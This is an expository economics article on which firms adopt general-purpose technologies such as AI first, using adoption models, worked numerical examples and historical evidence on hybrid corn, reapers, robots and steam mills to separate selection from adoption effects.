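# Which firms adopt general-purpose technologies first, and whether they were already the most productive

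## General-purpose technologies and the problem of comparing adopters with other firms

A general-purpose technology is one that firms in many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). Such technologies take years or decades to spread, and during that time the firms that use them usually look more productive than those that do not. The technology may cause some of this difference, but some of it may have existed before adoption because the first firms to adopt were already more productive. To estimate what AI would do for a firm that has not yet tried it, researchers have to separate the effect of the technology from that earlier difference.

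The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies in 1995. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, restate the definition's three traits. The first, general applicability, means that a wide range of industries can use the technology as an input. The second, technological dynamism, is fast and continuing improvement in what the technology does or what it costs. The third, innovational complementarities, means that having the technology gives its users more reason to innovate themselves. Electric motors, for example, went into factories, trams and kitchens, became smaller and cheaper, and gave factory owners a reason to rethink where they placed their machines.

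These traits reinforce one another. Better motors make it profitable to redesign factories, and as more factories are redesigned, the larger market makes it profitable to improve the motors further. But producers and users can also each hold off because the other does, so the same technology could end up everywhere or almost nowhere.

Whether AI belongs on the list is debatable. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states without qualification that it satisfies all three conditions. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, written for the OECD, are more careful, saying that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, "appears to exhibit" the traits. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, call the evidence "suggestive". Their figures on improvement are the most concrete evidence.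 A graphics processor, the kind of chip that AI models run on, cost $349 in 2007 and delivered 0.3 teraflops of computing. One that cost $299 in 2024 delivered 15.1, so the price of a unit of computing fell by about 98 per cent. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training a model of a given size roughly every eight months through 2024.

Vannuccini and Prytkova disagreed. They called the label premature and thought it would probably turn out wrong, partly because each AI algorithm of the day was tied to one task. That reason is much weaker now that the same language model can debug a program and fill in an insurance claim. Their other reason has held up better, and it is the main argument of the published version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2024). They argue that AI is a system of algorithms, computing power and data, closer to an infrastructure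 than to a single invention. One could say much the same of electricity, though, so the objection may be more a criticism of the concept of a general-purpose technology than a reason to exclude AI from it. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, judged the early commercial uses of AI extremely profitable but narrow, and thought the technology needed some new innovations before it could serve many sectors. Baily and colleagues describe coding assistants and AI agents, which look like innovations of that sort, but they regard the effect on labour productivity as uncertain.

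When comparing firms, a technology's traits matter more than whether it is called general-purpose. The technology keeps improving, so a firm that adopted AI in 2018 bought something different from a firm that adopted it in 2026, and an effect found for one may not hold for the other. Users also have to do some inventing of their own, which economists call co-invention, so the gain may come years after the purchase.

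### What counts as adopting, and as adopting early

The traditional way to measure the spread of a technology is to count users. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, write the share of adopters in year t as m(t)/M, where M is the number of firms that could use the technology and m(t) the number that have taken it up. Plotted against time, this share usually traces an S: a slow start, a steep middle, a slow finish. The logistic curve is the standard equation for it:

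L(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

Here δ₁ is the ceiling that the share approaches in the long run, δ₃ sets the speed of adoption, and δ₂ shifts the curve along the time axis. The curve is steepest at t = −δ₂/δ₃, when half of the eventual adopters have the technology. Early adopters are the firms that adopt during the flat stretch at the bottom left.

Whether a firm is an early adopter depends on how many firms eventually adopt the technology. If 60 per cent of firms end up using it, a firm that adopts it when 30 per cent have it is an average adopter, even though most firms still don't use it. Nobody knows the final share while a technology is still spreading, so calling today's AI users early adopters is partly a forecast of how many firms will use AI.

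Firms without a technology at a given date include not-yet-adopters, which will adopt it later in the period under study, and never-adopters, which will not. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, point out that a firm usually chooses between adopting now and deferring the decision, and seldom between adopting and never adopting. The benefits arrive over many years, while much of the cost, especially the cost of learning, comes at the start and cannot be recovered. A firm unsure of the benefits therefore has reason to wait until they look well above the costs, and a firm that has adopted rarely reverses its decision. Because adopters may resemble not-yet-adopters much more than never-adopters, the measured difference depends on which of these a researcher puts in the comparison group.

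The S-shaped adoption curve does not show whether early adopters were better firms. Hall and Khan explain that the curve appears if firms differ in how much they value the technology, but also if firms are all alike and hear of it from their neighbours at different times. In the second case, which firms adopt first could be mostly luck.

Counting adopters also hides how much each one uses a technology. Comin and Mestieri note that a company counts as an adopter whether one of its workers has the technology or all of them do. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer-controlled machine tools in British metalworking and engineering. They found that, many years after first use, most firms might have such tools while only a small part of the industry's output was made with them. Spread within firms lagged behind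 spread between firms throughout. Similarly, in polling that Baily and colleagues cite, half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

Measured adoption also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024) found in a 2018 survey that fewer than 6 per cent of American firms used any of five AI-related technologies, but that these firms employed just over 18 per cent of workers. Neither figure measures how many of those workers used the technologies themselves. If the definition of adoption is loose enough to include a firm with a single user, the technology can hardly explain much of any productivity lead that firm has.

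### What productivity measures

Productivity is output divided by input. Labour productivity is output, or value added (output minus bought-in materials and services), per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all the inputs that a researcher can measure. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, writes output as

Y = A · F(K, L, M)

where K is capital, L labour and M materials, and TFP is the multiplier A. If F has the common Cobb-Douglas form, this becomes

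TFP = Y / (K^a · L^b · M^c)

with each exponent giving the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 per cent.

The choice of productivity measure matters a good deal when the technology comes as equipment. A factory that buys robots and makes the same output with fewer people raises its labour productivity, but if the robots cost as much as the labour they save, its TFP may not change. TFP has a weakness too. It is a residual, so it includes whatever the researcher could not measure, such as better-trained staff and software that the firm wrote for itself. A firm that spends a year reorganising around a new technology uses working hours that produce little output, which is one reason measured productivity can fall before it rises (the J-curve).

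Firms differ widely on these measures, and did so well before the current wave of AI. Syverson found that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of TFP makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. He cites ratios above five to one for China and India. The differences also persist. Regressions of a producer's TFP on its TFP a year earlier give coefficients of about 0.6 to 0.8, so a plant 20 per cent above its industry's average will, on average, be about 12 to 16 per cent above it a year later. With differences this large and persistent, a technology that did nothing for productivity would still appear to raise it substantially if the best plants were the ones that adopted it.

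Differences in price also complicate productivity comparisons. The economist John Haltiwanger explains that most databases on firms contain no firm-level prices, so researchers measure real output as a firm's revenue divided by a price index for its whole industry. Suppose two workshops each make 1,000 chairs a year with ten workers, but one charges $100 a chair and the other charges $120. On a revenue-based measure, the second workshop is 20 per cent more productive, because revenue productivity is physical productivity multiplied by the firm's price. Syverson thinks this is acceptable, even desirable, if the $120 chair is better. If its maker merely faces less competition, the difference reflects market power.

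Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, while plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Young producers also charged less than established ones, so the usual measures understate how efficient the young are. For technology adoption, the error can therefore go either way. An old firm with a strong brand will look efficient whether or not it adopts anything, while a young firm that uses a new technology to cut its costs and passes the saving on to customers will appear to have improved less than it has. A more sophisticated method of estimating TFP does not remove the problem, because, as Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017) conclude, most methods yield revenue productivity anyway without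 data on prices and quantities.

### Splitting the adopter gap

The adopter gap is the difference in average performance between adopters and other firms at one date. The adoption effect is the difference between an adopter's actual performance and what its performance would have been without the technology. Nobody observes the latter. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a chapter of Scott Cunningham's online textbook, describes causal inference as predicting such a counterfactual and then comparing it with what happened.

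Adding and subtracting the counterfactual splits the gap into an adoption effect and a selection part:

adopter gap = (adopters with the technology − adopters without it) + (adopters without it − other firms without it)

The right-hand bracket is the selection part, the gap between adopters and other firms that would exist on the same date if no firm had adopted. The equation always holds because it is only arithmetic. However, both brackets include the adopters' performance without the technology, which is not in any data set.

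Selection takes several forms, and one can occur without the others. Under selection on levels, adopters were already more productive, or larger, before they adopted. Size and productivity are different measures, since a large firm may have only ordinary output per worker. Under selection on growth, adopters were already growing faster. Under selection on gains, the firms that would benefit most from the technology adopt it, whatever their starting size or productivity.

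Selection on levels or on growth may reflect reverse causality, where good performance leads to adoption, as when a profitable year leaves a firm with the cash for new machines. It may also reflect a common cause, such as a capable manager who runs the plant well and spots a useful technology early. In that case, the plant would have done well without the technology.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data on American manufacturers in which several factors affect both AI adoption and firm performance. Larger firms adopt AI earlier, but they also tend to differ from smaller firms in age, number of plants and production design. Most firms that use AI had already digitised their records and moved to cloud computing, so gains from digitisation can easily be mistaken for gains from AI. Management practices affect both the uptake of AI and its results.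 The paper controls for many such characteristics, but this does not remove the influence of those it did not measure. Selection does not necessarily make a technology look good enough to hide its drawbacks. In these data, AI use is at first associated with lower total factor productivity (TFP), even though the firms chose to adopt it.

### An invented example

The invented numbers below give value added per worker, in thousands of dollars, for two groups of firms before and after one group adopts a technology. The last column gives a figure that researchers could not observe.

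| | Before | After | After, if no firm had adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 122 | 130 | 125 |
| Other firms | 98 | 100 | 100 |

A survey taken afterwards finds adopters at 130 and other firms at 100, a gap of 30. Adopters would have reached 125 without the technology, so the adoption effect is 130 − 125 = 5. The other 25 is selection. Of this, 24 is selection on levels, because adopters already led by 122 − 98 = 24. The remaining 1 is selection on growth, because adopters would have gained 3 without the technology, while other firms gained 2. Treating the whole gap as the effect of the technology would give an estimate six times the true effect.

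A researcher with figures for both dates can make a much better estimate. Adopters rose by 8, but some of that rise would have happened anyway. The rise of 2 at the other firms is a reasonable guess at how much, and subtracting it gives 8 − 2 = 6. This before-and-after comparison removes the old lead of 24 entirely, but it assumes that adopters would otherwise have grown by the same amount as the other firms. They would have grown by 1 more, so the estimate is 6 instead of the correct 5.

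The error in this example is only 1, but it could be larger and in either direction. Suppose adopters reached 122 because of an unusually good year, which gave them the money to buy the technology. Without the technology, they might have fallen back to 120. The true effect would then be 10, but the before-and-after comparison would still give 6. Data for several earlier years help because they show whether the two groups were already drifting apart and whether the last year before adoption was unusual. But they cannot rule out that something else changed for the adopters when they adopted.

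The comparison also assumes that the other firms would have stood at 100 even if the adopters had not adopted the technology. If adopters took customers from them, or taught them something, the technology partly caused that figure too. McElheran and colleagues found sizeable spillovers of this kind inside large companies, from plants that used AI to sister plants that did not.

If the other firms in the original example would gain only 2 from the technology, perhaps because they lack the data or skilled staff to use it well, an estimate of 5 would still be correct for adopters but too high as a forecast for the rest. The other firms would reach 102 if they adopted, whereas projecting from the adopters' gain would put them at 105 and projecting from the raw gap would put them at 130. If one firm in five is an adopter and all firms are the same size, the average effect across all firms is 0.2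 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, about half the effect on adopters.

*Unconfoundedness*, another chapter of Cunningham's textbook, explains that a simple difference in means contains both selection bias and a bias from unequal effects unless adoption is independent of how firms would fare with and without the technology. Here the raw gap of 30 consists of this average effect, which is 2.6, plus 25 of selection bias and 2.4 of bias that arises because the firms with more to gain are the ones that adopted. Knowing exactly how productive every firm was beforehand would not remove the 2.4.

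Firms that have not adopted a technology may stand to gain more from it than firms that have. Suri, in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, estimated individual farmers' returns to hybrid maize and found that those with the highest gross returns did not plant it, because poor infrastructure made the seed expensive for them to get. Farmers with lower returns did plant it, and a marginal group with returns of about zero switched in and out. All of these choices were sensible given the gains after costs, but productivity studies usually measure something closer to the gains before costs. If firms that hold back from a new technology resemble the farmers far from a seed dealer, the adopters' gains would understate what those firms stand to gain, and a fall in the cost of adopting could be worth more than comparisons among current users would suggest.

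A survey or archive that covers a single date can show the gap of 30 between adopters and other firms. Records that follow the same firms over time can also show the 24 that existed before adoption and, if they go back far enough, any earlier difference in growth. A natural experiment with a sound instrument (a factor that affects performance only by shifting adoption) isolates the effect of adoption for the firms whose decision the instrument changed. A randomised trial gives the average effect of offering the technology to the participating firms, which may include some that would never have bought it. Industry data on leading and lagging firms measure the gap between them but don't identify its cause.

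## Theories of which firms adopt first

Economists have built models in which the S-shaped adoption curve arises because firms hear of a technology at different times, and others in which it arises because firms differ in how much they would gain from it. If gains differ, the first adopters may be unusually large, productive or young, depending on where the gains and costs come from.

### Adoption as an epidemic

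Suppose a technology would pay for every one of M firms, but a firm adopts it only after learning about it from a firm that already has it. When m firms have it, the chance that any other firm meets one of them is proportional to m/M. There are M − m other firms, so the number of new adopters per year is

dm/dt = b · m · (M − m) / M

where b measures how readily contact leads to adoption. With 100 firms and b = 0.5, adoption runs at 4.5 firms a year when ten firms have the technology, 12.5 when fifty have it, and 4.5 again when ninety do. Added up over time, these numbers trace the logistic S-curve. Economists call this the epidemic model because the same equation describes a simple infection.

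Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted this curve to the share of corn acreage that American farmers planted with hybrid seed. For each area he estimated the curve's ceiling, its speed (b) and its position in time. With a ceiling of 100 per cent and b = 1, the share rises from 12 per cent to 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent over the next four years. With b = 0.5, the same rise takes eight years. Iowa was among the fastest states, going from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940.

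Griliches treated the curve as a summary of the data, "perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a simple average", and did not claim that seed spread like a disease. He tried to explain why the curve's three numbers differed across 31 states and 132 farming districts. Much of the difference in starting dates came from supply, so a late adopter may have had no suitable seed available. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places with the most corn to plant. Griliches (1960) warns in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* against blaming southern farmers for being slow, because good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s and the South only in the mid-1940s.

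Once seed was available, profitability explained much of the difference in how quickly districts adopted hybrids. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high. Across the 132 districts, Griliches found that those with 10 per cent higher yields before hybrids arrived adopted them about 6 per cent faster, and those with 10 per cent more corn acres per farm adopted them about 4 per cent faster. The two variables accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of adoption speed.

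Districts with the best land and the biggest farms adopted fastest, which looks like selection on levels. Because the comparison is between districts, it cannot show whether the better farmers within a district adopted first. Griliches accepted that education and social standing might affect which individuals adopt early, even if they averaged out across regions. He also found it hard to separate the effects of poor corn from those of poverty, since the two occurred together in most of the country.

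Edwin Mansfield applied the epidemic model to industry in 1961, studying how twelve innovations spread among firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. In his model, a firm without the technology becomes more likely to adopt it as more of its rivals do, because their experience reduces the risk and their lower costs put pressure on its prices. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable, and more slowly when they required a large investment relative to a firm's assets.

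Mansfield (1963), in *The Speed of Response of Firms to New Techniques*, found that large firms adopted earlier, as did firms that expected a higher return from the particular investment. A firm's growth rate, overall profitability, liquidity and the age of its president had no clear effect, so a record of good performance did not predict early adoption in these industries. Size may have predicted it partly because a firm counts as an adopter once it installs the new equipment anywhere. A railway with many depots, for example, is more likely to have old equipment due for replacement in at least one of them.

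The epidemic equation also doesn't explain which firms adopt first. If m is zero, dm/dt is zero too, so adoption never starts. The model only works if a few firms take up the technology without learning from a user.

### Thresholds and the mechanical reaper

The economic historian Paul David offered a different explanation in 1966, in a study of the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest. A reaper cost about the same whoever bought it, but the labour it saved depended on how much grain there was to cut. If c is the yearly cost of owning a reaper, L the days of labour it saves per acre and w the daily wage, the machine pays on farms with more than

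S* = c / (L · w)

acres of grain. Cheaper reapers or higher wages lower the threshold and bring in the next group of farms. David put the threshold at roughly 46 acres around 1850 and 35 a few years later.

This model also produces an S-curve, without farms having to copy one another. Many farms are mid-sized, and few are very large or very small. As the size threshold for adoption falls steadily, a few farms adopt at first, then many, then a few again.

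Purchase records fit the threshold theory less well. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers of reapers. Farmers shared machines and hired out reaping services to their neighbours, so the relevant acreage was the amount a reaper could cut across the district. Two 25-acre farms could together pass a 46-acre threshold. Firm size should matter less whenever firms can rent a technology or pay for it by use, as with much software today.

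Size can also be a result of adoption. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, found that larger farms were more likely to get tractors and that tractors made farms larger. A survey that measures size only after adoption will therefore overstate the importance of the original threshold.

### A worked example

The threshold model is easiest to follow with a single year's costs and savings. Suppose a technology costs 100,000 a year, whatever the size of the firm, and saves 2 per cent of the firm's other costs. It pays if

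0.02 × costs > 100,000

which means costs above 5 million. If the price falls to 40,000, the threshold falls to 2 million.

| Firm's yearly costs | Yearly saving | Net gain at a price of 100,000 | Net gain at a price of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 30,000 | −70,000 | −10,000 |
| 3 million | 60,000 | −40,000 | 20,000 |
| 6 million | 120,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |

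At the higher price of 100,000, only the two larger firms adopt, and a survey would show a large size gap between adopters and the rest. The technology saves all four firms the same 2 per cent of their costs, but their gains differ after they pay for it. The firm with costs of 10 million cuts its total costs by 1 per cent and the firm with 6 million by a third of 1 per cent, while the firm with 3 million would be worse off. A researcher who counts the technology among the inputs would therefore find a larger gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at bigger adopters, even though the technology works no better there.

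The early adopters in the example need not have been more productive beforehand, and may even have been less so. If two firms produce the same output, one for 4.5 million and the other for 5.5 million, only the second, less productive firm adopts at a price of 100,000, because it has more costs to save. To predict that productive firms adopt first, a model must include a reason why productive firms are also larger.

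### Fixed costs when productivity differs

Competition for customers supplies the reason in the model of Bustos (2011), in *Trade Liberalization, Exports, and Technology Upgrading*. Each firm starts with a productivity level φ, which is a matter of luck. Measured in labour, making q units costs

f + q/φ with the old technology, and ηf + q/(γφ) with the new one

where f is the fixed cost of the old technology, η is above 1 because the new technology has a higher fixed cost, and γ is above 1 because it makes each unit cheaper. A productive firm charges less and so sells more. For a firm that sells only at home, the new technology pays if

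(γ^(σ−1) − 1) · B · φ^(σ−1) > (η − 1) · f

Here B reflects the size of the market and the strength of competition, and σ is the percentage by which a firm's sales volume falls when it raises its price by 1 per cent. The left-hand side rises with φ and the right-hand side is the same for every firm, so only firms above a cut-off productivity adopt. If σ is 4, a firm twice as productive as another has 2³ = 8 times the revenue and gains eight times as much from the same improvement.

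Bustos tested the model on Argentine manufacturers between 1992 and 1996, when Brazil removed its tariffs on their goods. Under the model, larger export revenues should make the fixed cost of upgrading technology worth paying for more firms. The average tariff cut of 24 percentage points raised firms' spending on technology by 22 to 32 per cent, and by about twice as much among firms between the median and the 75th percentile in size. This fits a cut-off for upgrading, since the largest firms would have upgraded anyway and the smallest still could not justify the cost.

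The test is weaker on productivity because the survey had no figures for value added. Bustos used employment relative to the industry average instead, so she confirmed a pattern by size. She measured spending on computers, software, patents and research, which is broader than the adoption of one technology. She also notes that Alla Lileeva and Daniel Trefler found a different pattern in Canada, where American tariff cuts raised productivity only among the least productive of the firms that began to export. A firm with low productivity may need an unusually large improvement to justify a fixed cost, so the weaker firms that do adopt would be those with the most to gain.

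Two other arguments suggest that large firms adopt first. McElheran and colleagues point out that training a machine-vision system to spot defects costs much the same whether a factory makes a thousand parts or a million. And in a model by Pablo Mileni Munari, firms that automate can cut their prices and take customers from those that don't. The largest firms automate the most tasks, so they grow further while their rivals shrink, which widens the gap between adopters and non-adopters.

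### An estimate for Danish robots

Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, estimated a fixed-cost model from Danish records that link firms, workers and imports of industrial robots. Robots suit the model because firms tend to buy them in one go. About 70 per cent of adopters bought in a single year only, and the average adopter spent some 600,000 dollars on the machines. In the model a firm adopts when

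β · (expected value with robots − expected value without) > c + ε

where β discounts the future, c is a cost common to all firms in a given year, and ε is a cost peculiar to the firm, such as a factory layout that happens to suit robots or to obstruct them. The firm pays once and cannot recover the money.

In the year before they bought robots, adopters typically had about seven times the sales and five times the employees of other firms in the same industry, based on the average logarithms that Humlum reports. That is about 30 per cent more sales per worker. Sales include the value of bought-in parts, so this is not an exact measure of labour productivity, but it suggests that adopters differed from other firms in more than size.

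The estimates also show that the fixed cost only partly explains which firms adopted. In 2018 adopters were on average 2.61 times as large as other manufacturers. If size had not affected adoption, the ratio would have been about 1.2, because Humlum estimates that robots raise a firm's sales by 20 per cent. If the firm-specific cost ε had been the same for every firm, the ratio would have been about six. The actual ratio lay in between because many similar firms made different choices. Dividing 2.61 by 1.2 suggests that adopters would have been more than twice as large as other firms even without robots.

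The model also reproduces the slow spread of robots. By 2018, almost thirty years after industrial robots arrived, 31 per cent of Danish manufacturers had them. Humlum let the common cost fall at a steady percentage rate, but adoption still followed an S-curve because productivity in the model follows a bell curve, with a few firms at the top, a few at the bottom and many in the middle.

Humlum inferred the costs in the model from firms' behaviour. He estimates that in 2015 adopting cost the average adopter 25 per cent of a year's sales, whereas the price of the machines and their installation suggests about 13 per cent. Reorganising production could account for the difference. But a model that infers costs from firms' decisions not to buy will also count as a cost any reluctance that comes from not knowing about the machines or doubting their value. Some of the estimated cost could therefore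 reflect the slow spread of information in Mansfield's model.

Humlum also assumes that robots raise productivity by the same proportion in every firm, so large firms gain more money from them but not a larger percentage. The model therefore cannot show whether a small firm that has not adopted robots would get the same percentage gain as the adopters.

A firm may also delay buying a robot that would already be profitable, because robot prices are falling and the money can't be recovered once spent. In Humlum's simulations, a temporary tax on robots delays adoption more than a permanent one of similar size, because firms wait for it to expire. The worked example leaves out this reason to wait, since the firm pays for the technology one year at a time.

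### Why established firms may hold back

In all of these models, a firm's existing business only helps it to adopt. In other theories it discourages adoption, starting with an argument Kenneth Arrow made in 1962, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns 400,000 a year from an old product, and a new one would earn 500,000 for whichever firm introduced it. The monopolist would gain only 100,000, because the new profit would replace the old, while a newcomer would gain 500,000. If the new product costs 200,000 a year to introduce, only the newcomer will introduce it.

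The replacement effect depends on the old profit being safe. If a newcomer would cut that profit to 150,000, the monopolist is choosing between profits of 500,000 and 150,000, and the 200,000 is well worth paying. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982, and it often favours the incumbent. The replacement effect is strongest where a new technology makes an old product or process obsolete and no rival is close behind. It matters little for a cheaper way of running the payroll, which replaces no revenue.

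Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko (1996) focused on skill rather than profits. In their model, a firm gets better at a technology by using it, but only part of what it has learned carries over to the next one. Suppose the old technology could produce 100 if used perfectly and the new one 120. An expert firm loses 5 per cent to mistakes with the old technology and would at first lose 25 per cent with the new one. Switching would cut its output from 95 to 90, so it keeps the old technology. A novice loses 40 per cent with the old technology and would at first lose 45 per cent with the new one. Switching would raise its output from 60 to 66, so it adopts the new technology. If practice eventually cuts the novice's losses to 5 per cent, it will produce 114 and overtake the expert.

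In this example, the less productive firm adopts first. A researcher who surveyed the firms soon after the switch would find the adopter's output at 66 and the non-adopter's at 95, and might conclude that the technology was harmful, although it had raised the adopter's output by a tenth. The result depends on the expert being somewhat impatient. An expert that cared enough about later years would accept 90 for a while in order to reach 114. But if the new technology were only slightly better than the old, even a patient expert might never switch.

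A third reason to hold back is the cost of co-invention, the work a firm must do to adapt a new technology to its own operations. Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein (1996) studied the move from mainframe computers to networks of smaller machines. The firms with the largest and most complicated business systems were often slow to move because they had to rewrite software and redesign procedures, and could not buy either ready-made. Sites that used computers mainly for engineering and scientific work had less to redo and moved earlier. Falling hardware prices did little to reduce the cost of co-invention.

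Whether co-invention favours large firms can depend on how similar their operations are. A company with forty identical warehouses can work out a new routine once and copy it, which makes co-invention another fixed cost that favours large firms. If the warehouses all run differently, the company has to work out a routine for each one, so the cost grows with the company.

The worked example can include these obstacles. Suppose an incumbent has costs of 10 million. Adopting would save it 200,000, but it would pay 100,000 for the technology and lose 150,000 from disruption to its existing operations. It would be 50,000 worse off, so it does not adopt. An entrant with costs of 6 million and no existing operations to disrupt would save 120,000 and pay 100,000. It would gain 20,000, so it adopts even though it is smaller.

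If disruption raises every incumbent's costs by 1.5 per cent, the net saving for incumbents is only 0.5 per cent. An incumbent then adopts only if its costs exceed 20 million, while the threshold for an entrant is 5 million. When the price falls to 40,000, the thresholds fall to 8 million and 2 million. Among firms of the same age, the larger ones adopt first, and among firms of the same size, the younger ones do. Because older firms also tend to be larger, adopters could be either older or younger on average than other firms.

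Counting only one year of savings makes the incumbent seem less willing to adopt than it usually would be, because the disruption may happen only once while the savings recur. Over two years, ignoring interest, the incumbent with 10 million in costs would gain 2 × 100,000 − 150,000 = 50,000, so it would adopt. Established firms would hold back for a decade only if the disruption lasted, their managers were short-sighted, or the old equipment remained nearly as good as the new. Owners of water-powered mills, who had already paid for their dams and wheels, faced this kind of choice when steam engines arrived.

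### Why early effects can look small or negative

Co-invention also affects a firm's measured productivity after adoption. A firm that takes up a general-purpose technology also invests in new procedures, training, data and software of its own, but statistics mostly leave these assets out. At first the firm uses workers and equipment to create assets that don't count as output, so its measured productivity falls. Later the assets help it produce more but don't count as inputs, so its measured productivity rises by more than its true efficiency. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) called this pattern the productivity J-curve.

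A firm with 100 workers might have value added of 10 million, or 100,000 per worker. In the first year it assigns ten workers to redesign how it operates, and value added falls to 9 million, or 90,000 per worker. If the new procedures are worth 1 million, the firm has produced as much as before. The ten workers then return to their usual work, and value added rises to 11 million a year. A study that ended after the first year would show a loss of 10 per cent, while one that compared the first year with later years would show a gain of 22 per cent.

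The dip can hide the fact that adopters were already more productive, as well as the benefits of adoption. Suppose adopters started at 110,000 per worker and other firms at 100,000. A 10 per cent fall would put adopters at 99,000, so a survey in that year would show almost no difference between the groups. It would not show the adopters' original lead or the investment they were making.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson wrote mainly about national statistics, which can omit a large amount of intangible investment. They estimated that counting the intangible investment connected with computer hardware and software would raise the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by about 16 per cent. In a single firm, the dip in productivity may be partly real, because production lines stop, staff make mistakes and some redesigns fail. In Rodrigo's (2021) model of robot adoption, productivity gains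 arrive late because firms need time to reorganise. McElheran and colleagues attribute a dip in American factories to both real disruption and mismeasurement.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that doesn't work, since any disappointing result could be a temporary dip. To tell a temporary dip from a failed technology, researchers have to follow adopters long enough to see a recovery and include the firms that closed in the meantime. If the data include only surviving firms, average productivity can rise even if no firm improved.

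The table gives each theory's predictions about which firms adopt first, with a firm's other traits held fixed. It leaves out the J-curve because it concerns results after adoption.

| Theory | Size | Prior productivity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | No prediction in the simplest form | No prediction | No prediction |
| Threshold | Larger firms first, unless firms can share or rent | No direct prediction | No direct prediction |
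| Fixed cost with unequal productivity | Larger firms first | More productive firms first, because they sell more | No direct prediction |
| Replacement effect | Firms with large, safe profits from the old technology later | Highly profitable incumbents later | Newcomers first |
| Skills tied to the old technology | No direct prediction | Firms that are best at the old technology later | Less experienced firms first |
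| Co-invention costs | Larger firms first if they can copy one solution, later if their operations are complex | No direct prediction | Firms with fewer old systems, often younger ones, first |

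## Historical records of steam, spinning machines and electricity

Theories of adoption differ on whether established firms adopt early because they are large or hold back because their old technology still works. Steam engines, spinning machines and factory electricity finished spreading long ago, so historians can compare their first users with later ones. Census returns from the time list individual plants, including many that soon failed, and returns from several decades show which plants opened, changed technology or closed. The returns usually give a plant's sales, workers and equipment, but rarely any measure of how well its owner managed it. They also omit plants that opened and closed between two counts.

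### Steam in American mills

In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied about 80,000 entries for flour and lumber mills in 689 counties, taken from the handwritten returns of the American manufacturing censuses of 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. They matched mills from one census to the next by name, industry and place. Steam and water mills are useful to compare because they differed little except in their power source. Both kinds of mill bought the same grain or logs and sold the same flour or boards to the same neighbours. A steam engine turned the same machinery as a water wheel, so switching took little co-invention.

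Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam made each extra unit of output 9 per cent cheaper to produce than water power did. But a steam mill had fixed running costs of about 757 dollars a year, against 269 for a water mill, because even a small one needed an engineer and a fireman and burned fuel all day. At unchanged output, steam therefore saved money only for mills whose other running costs exceeded about 5,400 dollars a year, the level at which a 9 per cent saving covers the extra 488 dollars. The median mill in 1850 sold only about 2,500 dollars' worth a year. A mill that used its lower costs to win customers could make steam pay at a smaller size. The engine also cost more at first, at about 1,029 dollars compared with 433 for a water installation in an average county, though it later became cheaper.

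Steam spread mainly because steam mills opened and water mills closed. Mills that had opened since the previous census were about four times as likely to use steam as surviving mills that had used water at that census. In 1860 the shares using steam were 29 and 8 per cent, and by 1880 they were about 47 and 12 per cent. New mills made up 84 to 90 per cent of all steam mills in each of these years, while old water mills that had switched made up only 3 to 6 per cent.

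Hornbeck and colleagues argue that the older mills held back from steam because their owners had already spent money on dams, ponds and wheels, which they could not move or resell. They estimate that switching cost about two months' revenue, and that more than nine-tenths of this was the lost value of water equipment, which is distinct from the lost profits behind the replacement effect. Size does not explain the delay, because the older mills sold about 14 per cent more than new mills on average and so, if anything, had more to gain from steam.

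In the model, an established water mill has to be more productive than a new mill before steam is worth buying. Between these two productivity cut-offs, equally productive mills use different power only because one opened before engines were cheap enough. Because the older mill counts as a non-adopter, the productivity gap between adopters and non-adopters is smaller than it would be if every mill could choose afresh.

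Steam mills nevertheless sold about 2.3 times as much as water mills, comparing average log sales. Steam itself accounted for some of that gap. If a 1 per cent fall in costs raises a mill's revenue by about 5 per cent, as the model assumes, a 9 per cent cost advantage would raise sales by roughly 56 per cent. Dividing 2.3 by 1.56 suggests that the steam mills would have been about one and a half times as large as the others even if every mill had used water. This estimate of selection on size depends heavily on the assumed response of customers. The census gives no direct measure of efficiency, and few returns contain usable prices. Among mills that made a single product in 1880, those with steam charged about 6 per cent less for lumber and 1 per cent less for flour, so revenue figures probably understate the efficiency of steam mills.

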